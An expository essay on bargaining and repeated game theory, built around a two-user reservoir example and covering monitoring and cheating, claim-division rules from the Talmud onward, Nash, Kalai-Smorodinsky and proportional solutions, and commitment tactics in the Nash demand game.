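# Keeping proportional bargains between parties with conflicting aims when each sees only part of what the other does

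## What must two parties with incompatible aims agree on?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties divide something they all want. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this the distributional side of bargaining, in which one party's gain is another's loss. The theory of repeated games studies whether the parties keep to their division when they will meet again and nobody forces them to comply. Both theories apply to two farmers sharing a canal and to two governments with a trade treaty. They have to choose one division out of many, and then each has to refrain from taking more than its share, even when it easily could. That restraint is harder to count on when each party sees only part of what the other does.

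### A reservoir with too little water

Two users, A and B, share a reservoir that holds 100 units of water each season. Each user's claim is the amount it says it needs or is owed. A claims 90 units and B claims 60, for a total of 150, so at least one must get less than it claims. If they agree to divide the water in proportion to their claims, which is one of several rules they could choose, A gets 60 units and B gets 40.

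During the season, each party can keep to its agreed share or grab more. If both keep to their shares, those shares are their payoffs. If only A grabs, A gets its full 90 and leaves 10 for B. If only B grabs, B gets 60, A gets 20, and the rest spills. If both grab, half the water goes to waste and each gets 25.

| | B keeps to its share | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its share | A 60, B 40 | A 20, B 60 |
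| A grabs | A 90, B 10 | A 25, B 25 |

A gets more by grabbing whatever B does: 90 rather than 60 if B keeps to its share, and 25 rather than 20 if B grabs. B also gets more by grabbing: 60 rather than 40 if A keeps to its share, and 25 rather than 10 if A grabs. In the terms of *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), grabbing dominates keeping, because it gives a player more whatever the other does. The paper also defined what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. A dominated strategy can't be part of a Nash equilibrium, so a single season has exactly one, in which both users grab and get 25 each. If both kept to their shares, A would get 60 and B would get 40.

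Changing the split would not solve the problem. A gains by grabbing whenever its agreed share is below 90, and once A grabs, B does better by grabbing too.

The 25 units are each user's conflict payoff, which is what a party gets without an agreement or if the agreement collapses. The splits worth discussing are those that give each user more than 25, because both gain from them. Since B claims only 60, A's share in these splits runs from 40 to just under 75. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set the value of no cooperation at zero and measured gains from there. On that scale, the 60/40 split is worth 35 to A and 15 to B.

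In his simple case, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, as when two people consider a swap and can each go home with what they brought. The reservoir is different because a water user's neighbour can keep a sluice open without the user's consent. It is closer to Esteban and Sakovics's account, in which the threat point (another name for the pair of conflict payoffs) is the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement.

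### The same game every season

Because the reservoir refills, A and B face the same choice every season, and each can base its choice on what it saw before. This is called a repeated game. Suppose that once A grabs, B grabs in every later season. A gains 30 units in the season when it first grabs (90 instead of 60) but loses 35 in each season after that (25 instead of 60). If B grabs first and A responds the same way, B gains 20 once and then loses 15 a season.

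Whether a one-time gain outweighs a stream of losses depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, A counts 60 units next season as 54 today and 60 units the season after as 48.6. An endless run of 60s adds up to 600. Game theorists usually multiply such a sum by one minus the discount factor, here 0.1, which gives 60 and makes it comparable with the payoffs in the table. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, states payoffs in this normalised form and calls a payoff individually rational if it is no lower than the level the others can hold a player down to. In the reservoir that level is 25 for both users, since either can get at least that much by grabbing, whatever the other does.

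If both parties are patient enough, an agreement on shares can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even without an outside authority. *Coexistence of Age and Throughput Optimizing Networks* (2019), a study of two networks that share radio spectrum, explains that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing because once the players expect a certain behaviour of each other, neither has a reason to depart from it.

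*Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013) argues that when competition is harmful enough to rule out efficient sharing in the short run, efficient sharing becomes more likely in the long run. The reservoir example suggests why this could be true. If fighting over the water left A with 45 units instead of 25, A would lose only 15 units a season in a permanent fight and would have much less to fear from being caught.

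Repetition doesn't settle which split to keep, though, because patient users could sustain either 60/40 or 50/50. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines a bargaining problem as one where all parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to none, but rank those agreements differently. He argues that states nearly always face two problems in sequence. They bargain over which deal to have, which is a coordination problem, and then they have to enforce it, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma (the standard name for games like the single season above). A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore describes only the enforcement. Fearon was responding to scholars of international relations, who habitually asked which of the two problems a given issue was.

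### What each side can see

B can respond to a grab only if it learns of one. Under perfect monitoring, each party sees everything the other did. In the reservoir, each outlet would have a reliable meter, and both users would read both meters.

Without meters, the two users might share one gauge that shows the water level. Rain and evaporation also change the level, so a low reading doesn't prove that somebody overdrew. The gauge gives a public signal, meaning that both users see the same noisy evidence about each other's actions. If there is no gauge and each user can measure only the flow at its own intake, each gets a private signal, which is noisy evidence that the other doesn't see. When B finds less water than it expected, A doesn't know B's reading and so can't tell whether B has grounds for suspicion.

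In such cases the payoffs in the table have to be averages over wet and dry seasons. If A's grab always left B with exactly 10 units, B would know that A had taken more than its share. Because inflow varies, a dry season can also leave B with 10 units when A took only its share.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, cites an example that goes back to the economist George Stigler, in which each firm sees its own sales, which depend on every firm's price and on random swings in demand. When sales fall, a rival may have secretly cut its price, or customers may have stayed away. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of shared information. If a public gauge reads low, A and B can both change their behaviour in the same season, and each knows that the other will. But B has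 to guess what A believes when the low reading is at B's own intake.

Partial monitoring is the general case, in which a party sees only some of the other's actions or sees them through noise. Some game theorists use the term more narrowly. Wolitzky, for example, applies it to settings where players observe each action either perfectly or not at all, as when B can read A's meter in some seasons and has no information in the others.

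### Three ways to end up with 25 each

The two users may never agree on a split, they may commit beforehand to incompatible demands, or they may reach an agreement that later collapses because of real or imagined cheating. These failures can look the same to someone watching the water, since both sluices stand open and half the reservoir is wasted. A better meter fixes only the third, because the first two have different causes.

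Failure to agree can happen between parties who know everything about each other. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two deals are on the table, each side holds out for the one it prefers, and whoever gives in first gets the worse deal. Say A wants 60/40, B wants 50/50, and each season of stalemate yields 25 units apiece. The equilibria in which agreement may not come at once have an expected delay, once the stalemate has begun, of

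10 / (r × 40) seasons.

The 10 is the number of units in dispute, and the 40 is the rest of the 50-unit total gain from agreement. The discount rate r measures how fast future payoffs lose weight. At r = 0.05 (a discount factor of about 0.95), the users waste five seasons on average before one gives in. At r = 0.01, they waste twenty-five. So the patience that helps them keep an agreement also makes it worthwhile to hold out for a better one. Part of this result comes from allowing only two deals, and Fearon concedes that real issues usually divide more finely.

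Hidden information makes agreement even harder. Suppose B has a private well that A doesn't know about, so conflict is worth 35 units to B instead of 25. A demands 70, thinking B will prefer the remaining 30 to a fight. B refuses, but it would also have refused without the well, as a bluff.

If both users expect any deal to collapse, Fearon points out, neither has a reason to make concessions for it, so they may not bargain seriously. Bad monitoring can therefore cause talks to fail before any agreement is reached, and a count of broken agreements would not include these failures.

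Bargaining can also fail because the parties make incompatible commitments. A commitment is a step that makes a later choice binding or hard to reverse. Schelling explained why a bargainer might want one. If B can see that A cannot accept less than 70 units, B must choose between 30 units and a conflict worth 25, so B takes the 30. But B can try the same thing. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer when signed but reaches the other side only later. If A signs a demand for 70 and B, who hasn't yet heard from A, signs a demand for 50, their binding demands total 120 units of a 100-unit reservoir.

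Neither party knew of the other's commitment in time. Nobody has cheated, and better knowledge of the water would not have helped. Both would now like a way out, but different ways out lead to different splits, so they have something new to quarrel about. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds on Schelling's idea with a formal model in which players can make concessions but face a penalty for doing so. The players either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones, lose time, and incur the penalty when they back down.

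A party may also cheat on an agreement that both accepted. Fearon represents the quality of monitoring by a detection lag, the time before the other side can notice a violation or respond to it. With no lag, neither side gains by reneging, so there is no enforcement problem. If B needs two seasons to find out, A collects 60 extra units before B can respond, and if B never finds out, A gets its 90 every season.

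Punishing a party that kept the agreement also does damage. Suppose A keeps to its 60 units, but a dry spell leaves B short, and B concludes that A has cheated and grabs in reply. On average that gives B 60 units and A 20, so A has now suffered a real grab despite doing nothing wrong. If A answers in kind, each gets 25, although neither meant to break the agreement. B could resolve to ignore doubtful readings, but then A could grab whenever B would be unsure what had happened. Wolitzky gives an extreme two-period example in which each player's private signal is independent of the other's. A player who fully expects cooperation attributes a bad signal to noise and carries on as before, so the other can cheat without consequence.

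### Checking acts and checking commitments

Verification is deliberate checking, by inspection, audit or reading of code, that a party did or will do what it promised. B can check what A did by reading A's meter after the season, but to check what A is bound to do, B has to look beforehand at whatever binds it, such as a contract, a lock on the sluice, or the program that runs the gate.

Checking the other party's acts takes effort and can fail. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which an upstream farmer decides whether to steal water and a downstream farmer decides whether to monitor. Monitoring takes effort even in a season when the upstream farmer is honest, and it detects a theft only with some probability. If it does detect one, the upstream farmer pays a fine and the downstream farmer receives a reward.

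Some acts leave no reliable trace. Schelling mentions a person who sells a vote in a secret ballot. Because the buyer can't see the vote, the bargain may have to depend on something visible, such as who won the election. The water users could likewise base their agreement on the reservoir's level at the end of the season. That would be easy to check, but it would make each of them responsible for the weather's effect on the level.

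Checking a commitment can sometimes replace measuring what a party does. If A fits an outlet pipe too narrow to carry more than 60 units in a season, B can inspect the pipe instead of reading the meter, though the inspection may miss things, such as a second pipe. In Schelling's military parallel, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

Other commitments still depend on somebody seeing the act. Suppose A deposits money with a bank and forfeits it if A draws more than 60 units. Even if B reads the deposit agreement and finds it sound, A will keep the deposit if nobody can tell how much A drew. B also has to ask who could cancel the arrangement. Schelling noticed this weakness in his example of a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can offer the third party a modest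 sum to release the buyer from the bet.

Schelling reserves the word "promise" for a commitment made to the other party in the bargain. Parties need promises whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat, and how many they need depends on the order of moves. Suppose B has promised to keep to 40 units if A keeps to 60, and B sees how much water A draws before drawing its own. If A grabs, B will grab too, since 25 is better than 10. A therefore chooses between 60 and 25, and keeps to its share without having promised anything. If they draw at the same time, one promise isn't enough, because the user who made none still gains by grabbing.

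B's promise is a conditional commitment when its content depends on what A has committed to. For example, B might bind itself to 40 units only if A has bound itself to 60. A then has to check the wording of the condition as well as how firmly the promise binds B. If each waits for the other to be bound first, neither commitment ever takes effect.

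## Why divide in proportion, and in proportion to what?

The 60/40 split of the reservoir is proportional to the claims, 90 units for A and 60 for B. B could object to using claims as the standard, or accept the claims but object to dividing in proportion to them. The users could instead receive equal amounts, or give up equal amounts of their claims. They could also ignore the claims and divide what they gain by agreeing, beyond the 25 units each would get in conflict, or base the split on who would win a fight. A would get between 50 and 70 units, depending on the standard.

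### Dividing by claims

*Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the rules economists have proposed for dividing a resource too small to satisfy every claim. Thomson dates the formal study of the problem to a 1982 paper by O'Neill. A rule in this literature distributes the whole resource and gives each claimant at least zero and at most the amount they claim.

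Under the proportional rule, each party gets the same fraction of its claim, which is two-thirds in the reservoir case. Aumann and Maschler (1985) observe in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* that modern law often divides a bankrupt estate this way. The reasoning is that every dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, no matter which creditor holds it.

Two other rules treat people alike, rather than dollars. Under equal awards, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed, so A and B get 50 each. Under equal losses, everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody ends up below zero. The claims exceed the water by 50 units, so A and B each give up 25, which leaves A with 65 and B with 35. Thomson traces both rules to the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides. According to Aumann and Maschler, Maimonides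 gave the creditors of an estate equal awards but divided the loss equally when every bidder at an auction backs out and the bidders must compensate the seller.

A fourth rule comes from a case in the Talmud. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The first gets three-quarters and the second one-quarter, whereas proportional division would give them two-thirds and one-third. Aumann and Maschler explain that the person who claims only half concedes the other half, so the two split equally the half they both claim. In the reservoir, B concedes 40 units by claiming only 60, and A concedes 10 by claiming only 90. They split the remaining 50 equally, so A gets 65 and B gets 35.

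These figures match the equal-losses division, and O'Neill reached them by another method. He imagined the claimants arriving in random order, each taking their full claim or whatever is left. If A comes first, the split is 90/10, and if B comes first, it is 40/60. The average is 65/35.

The garment rule and equal losses give different results when water is scarce. With 40 units in the reservoir, each user claims all of it, so the garment rule treats the whole 40 as disputed and gives each user 20. Equal losses would give A 35 and B only 5. Aumann and Maschler offer a psychological reason for treating a drought differently. They suggest that people who get more than half of their claim think about what is missing, while people who get less have given up on the claim and are glad of whatever they receive.

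Some Talmudic authorities thought the garment case irrelevant to bankruptcy because the two people holding the garment can't both be right, while all of a bankrupt's debts are valid. Aumann and Maschler accept the difference but don't think it rules out dividing the contested part equally. The reservoir case is closer to bankruptcy if the claims are genuine needs, and closer to the garment case if both users say they own the same water.

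### Splitting, merging and exaggerating claims

Suppose A registers half of its farm in a cousin's name, so the reservoir's users now claim 45, 45 and 60. Under the proportional rule, the two halves still get 60 units together. Under equal awards, each of the three users gets 33.3, so A's family collects 66.7 units instead of 50. Under equal losses, splitting the farm leaves the family with less water because it now bears two of the three equal losses, and small users would do better to merge. The table gives A's total share in this and other cases.

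| | Claims of 90 and 60 | A splits its claim into two of 45 | A claims 200 | Only 40 units of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60 | 60 | 76.9 | 24 |
| Equal awards | 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 20 |
| Equal losses | 65 | 56.7 | 100 | 35 |
| Contested garment | 65 | 56.7 | 70 | 20 |

With three users, the last row relies on a theorem by Aumann and Maschler, who proved that for any number of claimants there is exactly one division in which every pair shares its joint award as the garment rule would. The theorem also explains a passage that had puzzled commentators for two thousand years, in which creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300 get equal shares of an estate of 100 but 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200. From the estate of 200, the first two creditors get 125 between them. Under the garment rule, the one who claims 100 concedes 25 to the other and they split the remaining 100 equally,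 which gives 50 and 75.

Claimants can also manipulate a rule by moving claims among themselves. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with a bankrupt firm worth 6 and creditors who claim 1, 3 and 3. The equal awards rule pays them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor signs over one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. The first two creditors now collect 4 together instead of 3.5 and can share the extra 0.5.

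The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the requirement that no group should be able to change its total by transferring claims among its members. Ju and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, every rule that meets this requirement gives each claimant the sum of two amounts, one that doesn't depend on the claimant's own claim and one proportional to it. If people with no claim get nothing, the first amount must be zero, and if the awards must also use up the resource, only the proportional rule is left. Earlier results by O'Neill, Chun and Moulin are special cases of this work. When A and B are the only claimants, the requirement rules nothing out, because they share 100 units however they shuffle their claims. It starts to matter when a third user has a claim or when one user can pose as two.

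The proportional rule offers no such protection against exaggeration. If A claims 200 units and nobody checks, it gets 76.9. B can restore the 60/40 split by claiming 133, but by then the claims no longer reflect need. Equal losses is even more vulnerable, since A would get the whole reservoir by claiming 200. Under the garment rule, A gains 5 units by claiming the entire 100 and nothing further by claiming more. Aumann and Maschler remark that any debt beyond the whole estate might count as irrelevant, because nobody can get more than there is. If A and B capped claims at 100 under the proportional rule, A could gain only 2.5 units by exaggerating.

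Under equal awards, A can't gain by exaggerating its claim, since it gets 50 units whether it claims 60 or 6,000, but it can gain by inventing another claimant. Equal awards therefore suits parties who can count the claimants but can't check their needs, while the proportional rule is better when they can check how large a claim is but not who is really making it.

### Dividing the gain from agreement

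None of these rules takes the conflict payoffs into account. If a private well gave B 45 units in conflict, B would refuse the 40 that the proportional rule assigns it, however fair the claims were. A bargaining solution, by contrast, is a formula that picks one agreement based on both the conflict payoffs and the payoffs that each possible agreement would produce.

Nash listed the properties, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should have, then found the solution that has them all. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) set out his list in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*. Parties in interchangeable positions should get equal payoffs. No other agreement should be better for both parties. Measuring one party's payoff in different units should make no real difference. The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the outcome to stay the same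 when an agreement that the solution would not have picked becomes impossible.

Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies these four axioms, and it is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over conflict. A and B can gain 50 units together, and the product is largest when they gain 25 each, which gives the 50/50 split. That product is 625, compared with 35 × 15 = 525 for the 60/40 split. The claims of 90 and 60 have no effect on this result. But if B's conflict payoff rises to 35, the solution moves to 45/55, so a better fallback increases a party's share here, as a larger claim does under the proportional rule.

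Critics have objected mainly to the fourth axiom. Kapeller and Steinerberger describe two problems with the same conflict payoffs, where the second allows every agreement in the first and some others. Nash's solution gives the players 0.7 each in the first problem but 0.8 and 0.65 in the second, so one player gets less because more agreements are available.

Kalai and Smorodinsky responded in 1975 by replacing the fourth axiom with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if B's best possible payoff rises for every payoff A might get, B shouldn't end up with less. The only solution that satisfies this and the first three axioms gives the parties gains in proportion to their best possible gains. A's best possible gain is 50 units, since it could get 75 and leave B with its 25. B's best possible gain is 35, since it wants no more than 60 units. Dividing the 50 units of joint gain in the ratio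 50:35 leaves A with about 54.4 units and B with about 45.6.

This calculation follows *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) in counting only agreements that leave neither party worse off than conflict would. Without that restriction, A's best possible payoff would be 90 and the split would be 57.5/42.5. Kapeller and Steinerberger omit the restriction from their general formula, but the figures in their worked example depend on it.

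A narrower pipe affects the two solutions differently. If B's intake can carry at most 50 units, the Nash split stays at 50/50, because B wasn't going to get more than that. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B's best possible gain drops to 25 and the split becomes 58.3/41.7. B loses almost 4 units because the narrower pipe removes options it would never have used. If B reinstalls the wider pipe, A loses those 4 units, even though every earlier agreement is still possible.

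### A fixed ratio of gains

Kalai's proportional solution of 1977 fixes the ratio of the parties' gains over what each would get in conflict. If A and B use the 3:2 ratio of their claims, A gains 30 units and B gains 20, for a split of 55/45. This differs from the claims rule's 60/40 split because Kalai's solution applies the ratio only to the gains.

*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) restates Kalai's theorem in a version improved by Roth. It shows that the proportional solutions are the only ones that satisfy five axioms. The first two require that doubling all possible gains doubles everyone's gain, and that everyone does better than in conflict. The next two are independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity. The fifth requires that small changes in the available agreements lead to small changes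 in the outcome. The theorem doesn't determine the ratio, so the parties have to get the 3:2 from somewhere else. If they insist on equal treatment, they end up with equal gains, a 50/50 split.

| | Split of the reservoir | Rescaling one party's payoff changes nothing | Removing unchosen agreements changes nothing | New agreements never hurt anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50/50 | Yes | Yes | No |
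| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 54.4/45.6 | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai, ratio 3:2 | 55/45 | No | Yes | Yes |

The property in the last column is called monotonicity, and it is useful when the parties can hide things from each other. In *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, Hu and Rocheteau (2020) study a buyer with limited cash. Under Nash's solution, the buyer's gain can fall as their cash increases, so the model requires that the buyer can't understate how much they have. Under Kalai's solution, having more cash never makes the buyer worse off, so they have no reason to hide any of it.

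The third column shows the drawback of monotonicity. To hold gains at 3:2, the parties must be able to say how much a gain to one is worth compared with a gain to the other. Units of water are easy to count, but suppose each unit earns A $1 and B $2. A 3:2 ratio in dollars gives A 37.5 units of gain and B 12.5, so the split moves to 62.5/37.5, and B gets less water because it earns more from each unit. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky splits are the same in dollars as in units. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two traditions in bargaining theory, one that treats utilities as meaningless numbers and another that gives them a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Kalai's solution is usable only in the second.

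Kalai also showed that under his solutions the parties can settle a smaller problem first, treat the result as the new conflict point, and still arrive at the same final division. Suppose the reservoir holds 80 units and snowmelt will bring 20 more. Starting from 25 each, A and B first share 30 units of gain at 3:2 and reach 43 and 37. They then split the snowmelt into 12 and 8, which takes them to 55 and 45, the same division as if they had settled all 100 units at once.

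The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. With 80 units, each user could gain at most 30, so the first step ends at 40/40. From there, each could gain at most 20 more, so the second step ends at 50/50. A single negotiation would end at 54.4/45.6. A would therefore push for one round of talks and B for two, and they would have to agree on the number of rounds before negotiating over the water.

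Parties may also want an interim deal while they wait to learn how much there will be to divide. A and B could agree that if talks break down before the snow melts, they will take 31 and 29 units instead of 25 each. These gains of 6 and 4 are in the ratio 3:2, so the deal doesn't change the final split under Kalai's solution. Rachmilevitch proved that, among solutions that meet a few weak conditions, only the proportional ones always allow such a deal.

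In Hu and Rocheteau's model, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers, and the agenda determines which solution they reach. If they negotiate over all the goods at once, the result is Nash's solution. If they negotiate over one tiny portion after another, the result approaches Kalai's. The buyer prefers a single negotiation, because the limit on the buyer's cash then favours the buyer. The seller prefers to sell in small portions, which delays when the cash runs out. Dutta had earlier derived Kalai's solution from the costs of backing down from a demand, but Hu and Rocheteau object that this requires comparing those costs between players.

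None of these solutions accounts for how tempted each user is to take more than the agreed share, so the split that is easiest to keep may differ from all of them.

### Dividing by power

The conflict payoffs of 25 each describe a season in which both users drain the reservoir. If they could instead fight for control of it and one would win, their conflict payoffs would depend on their strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out what this means for bargaining between states.

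Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, win or lose. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize is at least as good as fighting for both sides, and strictly better for both inside that range. In general, the range runs from A's probability of winning minus A's loss from fighting to that probability plus B's loss from fighting, so its width is the sum of the two losses. If the parties dislike risk, the range is wider.

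Dividing in proportion to power, 60/40, is the middle of this range. Nash's solution gives the same split, but only because the two costs are equal. If fighting cost A 0.05 and B 0.15, the range would run from 0.55 to 0.75 and Nash's solution would give A 0.65. Under Nash's solution, the party with the lower cost of fighting gets a share larger than its chance of winning.

Since a peaceful split always exists in this model, Fearon had to explain why wars happen. One explanation is that the parties disagree about the odds and have reasons to bluff. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A will hold out for at least 0.7 of the prize and B for at least 0.5, which together exceed the whole prize. Comparing evidence about their strength may not settle the disagreement, because each benefits from looking stronger than it is, and some evidence, such as a battle plan, loses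 its value when the other side sees it. Another explanation is that power may shift later, so neither side can trust the other to keep today's split. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, though he doubted that many issues are indivisible by nature.

### Where a fixed ratio wastes value

Even when both parties accept a ratio, applying it to each resource separately can leave both worse off than they could be. Say the reservoir supplies 50 units of water in spring and 50 in summer. A earns $1 from a unit of spring water and $3 from a unit of summer water, and B earns the reverse. If they divide each season's water 60/40, A gets 30 units in each season and earns $120, while B gets 20 in each and earns $80. If A takes all the summer water and B all the spring water, each earns $150, even though A gets 50 units instead of 60.

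A 60/40 entitlement can therefore sensibly be read as giving A at least 60% of the total value as A measures it, and B at least 40% as B measures it. The trade gives each of them 75%. In *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, Brandl and Mackenzie (2026) study how hard it is for a mediator to find such a division by asking the parties to mark and value pieces, even if they always answer honestly. For a 60/40 entitlement between two parties, a method by Cseh and Fleiner needs at most six questions. This maximum rises with the smallest common denominator of the shares. If the shares can't be written as fractions of whole numbers, as with a golden-ratio split of about 61.8% to 38.2%, Brandl and Mackenzie prove that no fixed number of questions is always enough.

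Some things can't be split or traded in parts. If only one user can hold the key to the dam, and the key is worth 100 units to either, they can draw lots so that A wins with probability 0.6. This gives A 60 units on average and the other user 40. If they fought with the same odds and each lost 10 units in the fight, they would average 50 and 30. Taking turns has a similar effect if A holds the key in three seasons out of five. Rachmilevitch cautions that the parties may have no trustworthy way to draw lots, or may consider the issue too important to gamble on. The loser of the draw must also accept the result.

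Parties can also gain by trading when their beliefs differ. Suppose A is 80% sure that the snow will melt early this year and B is 80% sure that it will melt late. They could agree that A takes its full 90 units if the melt is early, B takes its full 60 if it is late, and the other user gets the rest. A then expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 units, and B expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. Each expects more than under the fixed split, which gives A 60 units and B 40.

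*Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (Critch, 2017) derived the general rule for a machine that acts on behalf of two owners with different beliefs and aims. If no other policy is better for both owners, as each of them judges it, the machine must evaluate each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs, and multiply that owner's weight by the probability the owner had assigned to what the machine then observed. When the owners share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi requires. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed the result further and tested a simple agent built on it.

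If A and B start with weights of 3:2, an early melt changes them to 3 × 0.8 : 2 × 0.2, or 6:1, and a late melt changes them to 3 × 0.2 : 2 × 0.8, or 3:8. The user with the larger weight takes its claim first. Each later season multiplies the weights again. If the first year's melt is early and the second year's is late, the two cancel out and the weights return to 3:2, so A has priority in both years.

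Both users welcome this deal in advance because they disagree about when the snow will melt, and they can't both be right. An observer who considers early and late equally likely would expect A to average 65 units in the first season and B 35, which is 5 fewer than B gets from the fixed split. An early melt would also give B a more immediate reason to regret the deal, because B would get 10 units by keeping the agreement and 25 in conflict. Unless B values the agreement's later seasons enough, something has to bind B to the agreement before the snow melts.

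## Does committing to a demand in advance help or prevent agreement?

A party can bind itself to keep an agreement, as B would have to before the snow melts. It can also bind itself before there is any agreement, to win a larger share. Schelling's house buyer does this by betting $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but buying it for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, including the lost bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

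Negotiators have more ordinary ways to commit themselves to a demand. In one of Schelling's examples, union leaders want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that negotiators who bring back much less are incompetent. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 without risking their posts. A government can negotiate under a law that limits what it can concede, when the legislature won't meet in time to change that law. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for later accident claims.

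These tactics work only if the other side knows about them. A negotiator who stakes their reputation on a demand needs outsiders to learn both the demand and the outcome, so an opponent with no public audience of its own may push for secret talks. A bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's announcements can't deter them from making a commitment.

Schelling reasoned that if both sides could bind themselves perfectly and see each other's commitments immediately, the first to make a firm demand would win and no bargain would fail. Bargains can fail when each side commits before seeing the other's demand, as in his example of the two letters that cross.

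### Two demands at once

In 1953, Nash published a simple version of this situation, now known as the Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time. If the demands total no more than 100%, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100% form an equilibrium. If A asks for 80% and B asks for 20%, for example, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, and the same is true if both ask for 50%.

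The players may also randomise their demands. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen study a variant where compatible demands divide the whole pie in proportion to their size. In one equilibrium for a pie of 100 units, each player demands 20 with probability 0.4 and 80 with probability 0.6. Both players demand 80 in 36% of bargains and get nothing. On average, each player gets 32 units.

Every demand in these games is final, but union leaders can't be sure that their members will hold them to $2. Suppose A and B bargain over 100 units and get nothing without a deal. Each can try to bind itself to a demand of 80, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If neither side is bound, they split the units equally. If only one is bound, it gets 80 and the other takes the remaining 20. If both are bound, they get nothing. The table shows what A and B get on average.

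| | B tries to bind itself | B doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to bind itself | A 37.5, B 37.5 | A 65, B 35 |
| A doesn't try | A 35, B 65 | A 50, B 50 |

A and B each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of their bargains then fail, and each expects 37.5 units instead of 50. A single season at the reservoir has the same structure, except that here the damage comes before they have an agreement to break.

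The result depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If that probability is q and both sides try, each expects 50 × (1 − q²) units. At q = 0.1, only 1% of bargains fail. Above q = 0.6, a party that expects the other to try does better by not trying. At q = 0.9, it would get 23 units by not trying and 9.5 by trying.

That escape depends on the demand being fixed at 80. If A can choose its demand, it will ask for all 100 units, because a larger demand brings more when only A's attempt succeeds, and A gets zero regardless of its demand when both succeed. If B also demands everything, A expects 50 × (1 − q) from staying out and 50 × (1 − q²) from trying to commit. Trying is better whenever q is between 0 and 1, so both sides try and a share q² of bargains fails.

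According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that clashes between committed demands may be unavoidable when parties can attempt commitments only before the talks and the attempts may fail.

Ellingsen and Miettinen also considered commitments that cost a little to make. Pei (2025) restates their reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. If two flexible parties would split the pie 50/50 anyway, committing to 50 adds a cost and gains nothing, so neither side makes the moderate demands that would have been compatible. Suppose the pie is 100 units and commitments always succeed and cost one unit each. In one equilibrium, each side demands everything with probability 0.98, about 96% of bargains fail, and each side's expected payoff is one unit. In the other equilibria, one side takes the whole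 pie and the other gives way.

### When a party can back down at a price

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, attributes Ellingsen and Miettinen's result to their assumption that an attempt to commit is equally likely to succeed whatever a party demands. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, the first formal treatment of Schelling's idea, success instead depends on what the parties decide after naming their demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. Both then decide simultaneously whether to stick to their demands or accept the other's offer.

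Dutta reworks the model so that the cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole pie, which means a party with the high cost always sticks to its demand. He finds that if the chance of the high cost is below one-half, every equilibrium carries some risk that the parties fail to agree.

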